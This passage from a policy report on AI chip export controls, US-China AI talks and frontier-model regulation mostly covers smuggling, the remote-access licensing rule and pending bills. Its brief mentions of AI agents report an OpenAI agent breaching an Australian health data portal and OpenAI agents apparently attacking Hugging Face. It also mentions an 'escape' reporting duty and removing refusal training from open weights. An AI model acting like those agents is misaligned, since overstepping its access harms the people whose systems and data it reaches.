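Customs records offer a partly independent check on the scale of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same assumed price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is evidence of smuggling but not proof. C4ADS, a non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched for individual shipments and could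 identify only 50, worth $13.4 million. The most likely total still seems to be hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, though nobody has documented most of them.

These chips would be especially hard to include in an international compute registry. A Chinese company that declared them would expose its suppliers to prosecution and might lose access to new chips. A registry that China joined would therefore probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, and American politicians would find that hard to accept.

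### Legal sales and Chinese chips

Some American chips can enter China legally. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps sales of each product to China at half of what American customers have received. Buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.

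To support domestic chipmakers, China discourages companies from buying American chips, although it has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s by late 2026.

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The figures come from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new export controls. If each chip had half the computing power of an H100, which is only an assumption, those shipments would equal 286,000 H100s, about the low end of Epoch's estimate for all chip smuggling up to the end of 2025.

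Numbers alone don't show that Chinese developers can train leading models on these chips. Expansión reports that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training. American chips were faster, easier to get and came with more mature software. But that count predates Huawei's latest growth, and developers can serve customers with Chinese chips while saving their Nvidia chips for training.

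Most proposals for a compute registry start from the sales records of Nvidia and a few other American companies. Those records don't cover Huawei chips that stay in China. Each year that Huawei's output grows faster than Nvidia's, the United States can account for a smaller share of the world's AI chips without China's help.

### Rented computing power

Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. Since 2023, their subsidiaries abroad have needed a licence to receive these chips, a requirement that the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But the department had also advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the cloud company ships nothing to its customer.

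Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The US government has also investigated Megaspeed for smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

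In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule to close this route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give a company with a Chinese parent "a significant volume of computing power". The same applies to data centres serving companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

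The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. This gives the limit of about 760 H100s mentioned earlier, or some 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Because the limit is set in TPP, the number of chips a company can rent falls as chips improve.

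Fjordline, the fictional Norwegian cloud company, would need no licence to rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer. If the developer asked for 200 more, Fjordline would have to apply for one, even if the chips had been in Norway for years. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

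Exporters must keep records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that won't answer raises a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before shipping anything. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to the five countries listed earlier, including Malaysia and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where only certain preapproved companies are exempt.

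A customer could try to avoid the limit by splitting its orders. The limit covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. If a Chinese developer rented 700 chips at each of ten sites and trained one model across all of them, the sites would be linked. If it ran separate experiments at each site, they might not be, and the developer would have 7,000 chips for its research. BIS can require a licence in a particular case if it sees an unacceptable risk, but someone would first have to discover that the ten small customers were the same company.

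The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS also said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

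The US government has strong leverage over foreign data centres that want to keep buying American chips. BIS can cut off their supply, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. According to Mondaq, civil fines can reach about $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and serious cases can lead to prison. These penalties should deter an established cloud company more than a shell company that plans to disappear after one deal.

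Rented computing power is still easier to control than smuggled hardware, because a cloud company can disconnect a customer in minutes, while a smuggled chip keeps working in China for years. If well enforced, the rule could reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers within months, though some will probably turn to smugglers or Huawei.

### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to passing three stricter measures. Eastland reported that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had yet passed the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

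| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and restricts remote access to chips in overseas data centres |
| Match Act | Presses allies to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and imposes the limits from Washington if they don't |

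The White House may still object. In November it commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In a Fox News interview that month, President Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers after two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them. An 18-month ban would not prevent those sales.

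The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia then weakened this objection by announcing that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where its chips are. Like the delay-based checks described earlier, the software will work better against careless customers than against a government that can tamper with the chips. It also does nothing about chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

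A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has passed the Senate and would give people who report smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fine, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant could therefore receive at least $10 million from a $100 million fine. This seems a cheap way to improve enforcement, since any large smuggling operation needs drivers, warehouse staff and accountants who might report it.

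The Match Act depends on other countries because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make some of the equipment it covers. As introduced in April, it gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, so the Dutch government has reason to resist. In one concession, the latest version of the bill would let equipment makers continue servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

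### Models that anyone can download

Export controls do even less to restrict published weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it did not cover open-weight models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it, so American law now has no export control designed for model weights.

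How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and rely on tests of general ability. The real gap in a particular dangerous capability could be longer, because developers sometimes train models to do well on popular tests.

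OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by three to eight months, and that gap applies to cyberattacks, an open-weight model with similar abilities should appear between December 2026 and May 2027. Nobody could then force its users to pass identity checks, and a skilled user could remove its refusal training. The restrictions on Astra would have delayed wide access to these abilities by less than a year.

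When a safeguard in one country delays attackers by a few months, it helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. Software makers can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's partners found 129,000 flaws in one summer under such a scheme. Defences against a new biological weapon take longer, since a government may need years to stockpile vaccines or make every DNA supplier screen its orders.

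A jurisdiction that banned its own developers from publishing dangerous weights would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs. If California passed such a ban, a Chinese company could publish an equally capable model, and Californians could download it. The ban would still be worth having if Californian developers were well ahead, because it would keep the most dangerous weights private for as long as their lead lasted.

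### What each government can demand

Governments also have very different powers over developers.

| Jurisdiction | What it can demand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice of large training runs, a safety framework, test results and access for its own evaluations; it can restrict or recall a model | A developer can avoid the rules by keeping its model out of Europe |
| United States, federal government | Licences for exporting advanced chips | Tests and audits of models remain voluntary |
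| California, and New York from January 2027 | A published framework that the developer follows, and incident reports | Neither state can require approval before release |
| United Kingdom | No duties specific to frontier models | The AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees |
| China | A security assessment and registration before many public AI services launch; it can order a company to change or withdraw a service | The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally |

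China's government can stop a model's public release more easily than the American government can. But China's assessments mostly check for banned political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass them and still give dangerous help with a virus.

Chinese officials have started to address severe AI risks in guidance. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is advisory and sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop.

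Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made safety pledges in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about risks. These pledges resemble some of the commitments companies signed in Seoul, but they don't include thresholds or a promise to halt development.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. When the laboratory tested leading Chinese and foreign models against it, some passed yellow lines but none crossed a red line. This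 shows that Chinese researchers can apply the same kind of conditional rule as Western companies, although METR's list of company frameworks includes no Chinese developer.

Harm can also occur in a country with no authority over the developer. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. California could ask OpenAI for an incident report, but Australia had no comparable frontier law. A country in that position still benefits from other governments' rules.

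### Could the United States and China agree?

The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. China used that meeting to complain about American technology restrictions, according to the Bulgarian report *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, from 24 Chasa. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

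CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the main result announced after the September meeting in Washington, a direct line for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date and that neither side defined which incidents would count or what information they would share.

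On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Ng expected the two leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

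Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said that before the incident line could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to pass a report on. The United States has no federal reporting duty. A developer could meet California's 15-day deadline for reporting an escape, and Washington might still hear about it too late to warn Beijing. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the likely attackers.

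Both governments have good reason to go further, since neither wants terrorists or criminals to get a model that can attack hospitals or design a virus. In May, Bessent said a main aim was to keep non-state actors from obtaining such models, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This shared interest could support a joint rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. The rule would protect each country from the other's open-weight releases, but it would burden Chinese developers more because many of them rely on open-weight models to win users abroad.

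The concentrated supply chain for chips also makes an agreement easier to enforce. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, and only a few companies make the equipment needed to produce them. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on a registry, they could track nearly all new advanced chips. The same concentration gives the United States less reason to negotiate, since it can already withhold chips without China's consent. China has leverage too, because it can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium.

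Disagreement and distrust between the United States and China are formidable obstacles. In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which the United States is unlikely to accept. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could support. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has reason to suspect that the other wants safety rules to slow its rival down.

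A compute registry faces an extra difficulty because it requires talks about chips. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI dialogue might improve its atmosphere. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor China's account mentioned chips. That week, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule. The two governments can warn each other about incidents and compare test methods without discussing chips, but they would have to discuss them to check each other's training runs.

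An agreement on sharing incident reports and testing methods looks achievable in the next year or two, but one on inspections does not. A serious accident or a change of government in Washington could quickly change this. The more limited agreement would still make it easier to negotiate thresholds later, because officials would already have compared test methods and exchanged incident reports.

### Should one country act first?

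Opponents of acting alone fear that rivals would take the lead. The former congressman writing in Townhall compares chip controls with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign makers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, known as "ITAR-free" after the American arms regulations. He fears that Huawei will benefit from chip controls in the same way.

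The comparison is serious for chips, since Huawei's output is growing fast, but less convincing for safety rules. Export controls take customers away from American companies by design, while a duty to report incidents or test a model costs a leading developer a small part of its revenue. A customer might choose a Chinese model because it refuses fewer requests, but probably not because its American competitor had to publish a safety framework.

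A slowdown is a harder case. If a leader is L months ahead, and both sides' speeds are fractions of their current pace, the follower catches up after

L / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. With that lead, the formula gives:

| American developers' speed | China continues at full speed | China slows to 80% |
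|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 7 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 23 months |
| 80% | 35 months | Never |

Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so they might slow down too if American developers published less and released fewer models. Tighter chip controls would add to the effect. According to Expansión, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if the United States had banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026, with no smuggling, it would have gained 31 times as much AI computing power as China. The institute assumed that smugglers would bring in 276,000 chips that year, so the real advantage would be smaller.

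The table makes a stronger case for a moderate slowdown by the United States alone than for a long pause. At 80% of their current speed, American developers would stay ahead for almost three years even if China did not slow down. A complete pause would use up the lead in seven months. These results depend heavily on the size of the lead, which nobody can measure precisely, and on how soon Chinese developers could manage without American models to learn from. If AI begins to automate its own development, a small lead could become much more valuable, which would make giving up part of it riskier.

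Some measures don't threaten a country's lead in AI, so it can adopt them without waiting for other countries. Better protection for model weights helps preserve that lead, because anyone who steals the weights can catch up almost immediately. Reporting incidents and giving evaluators access slow research very little.

Acting first can also lead others to follow. Several American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the European Union's Code of Practice because they wanted to sell in Europe, and New York and Illinois followed California's law. But these examples involve allies and states within one country, and China has less reason to copy an American rule. The United States could give China a reason by making part of the rule conditional. For example, a law could require American developers to wait 30 days before using a new model to build its successor, and extend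 the wait to 90 days once China adopted a rule that inspectors could verify. American developers would then risk only a small part of their lead if China refused.
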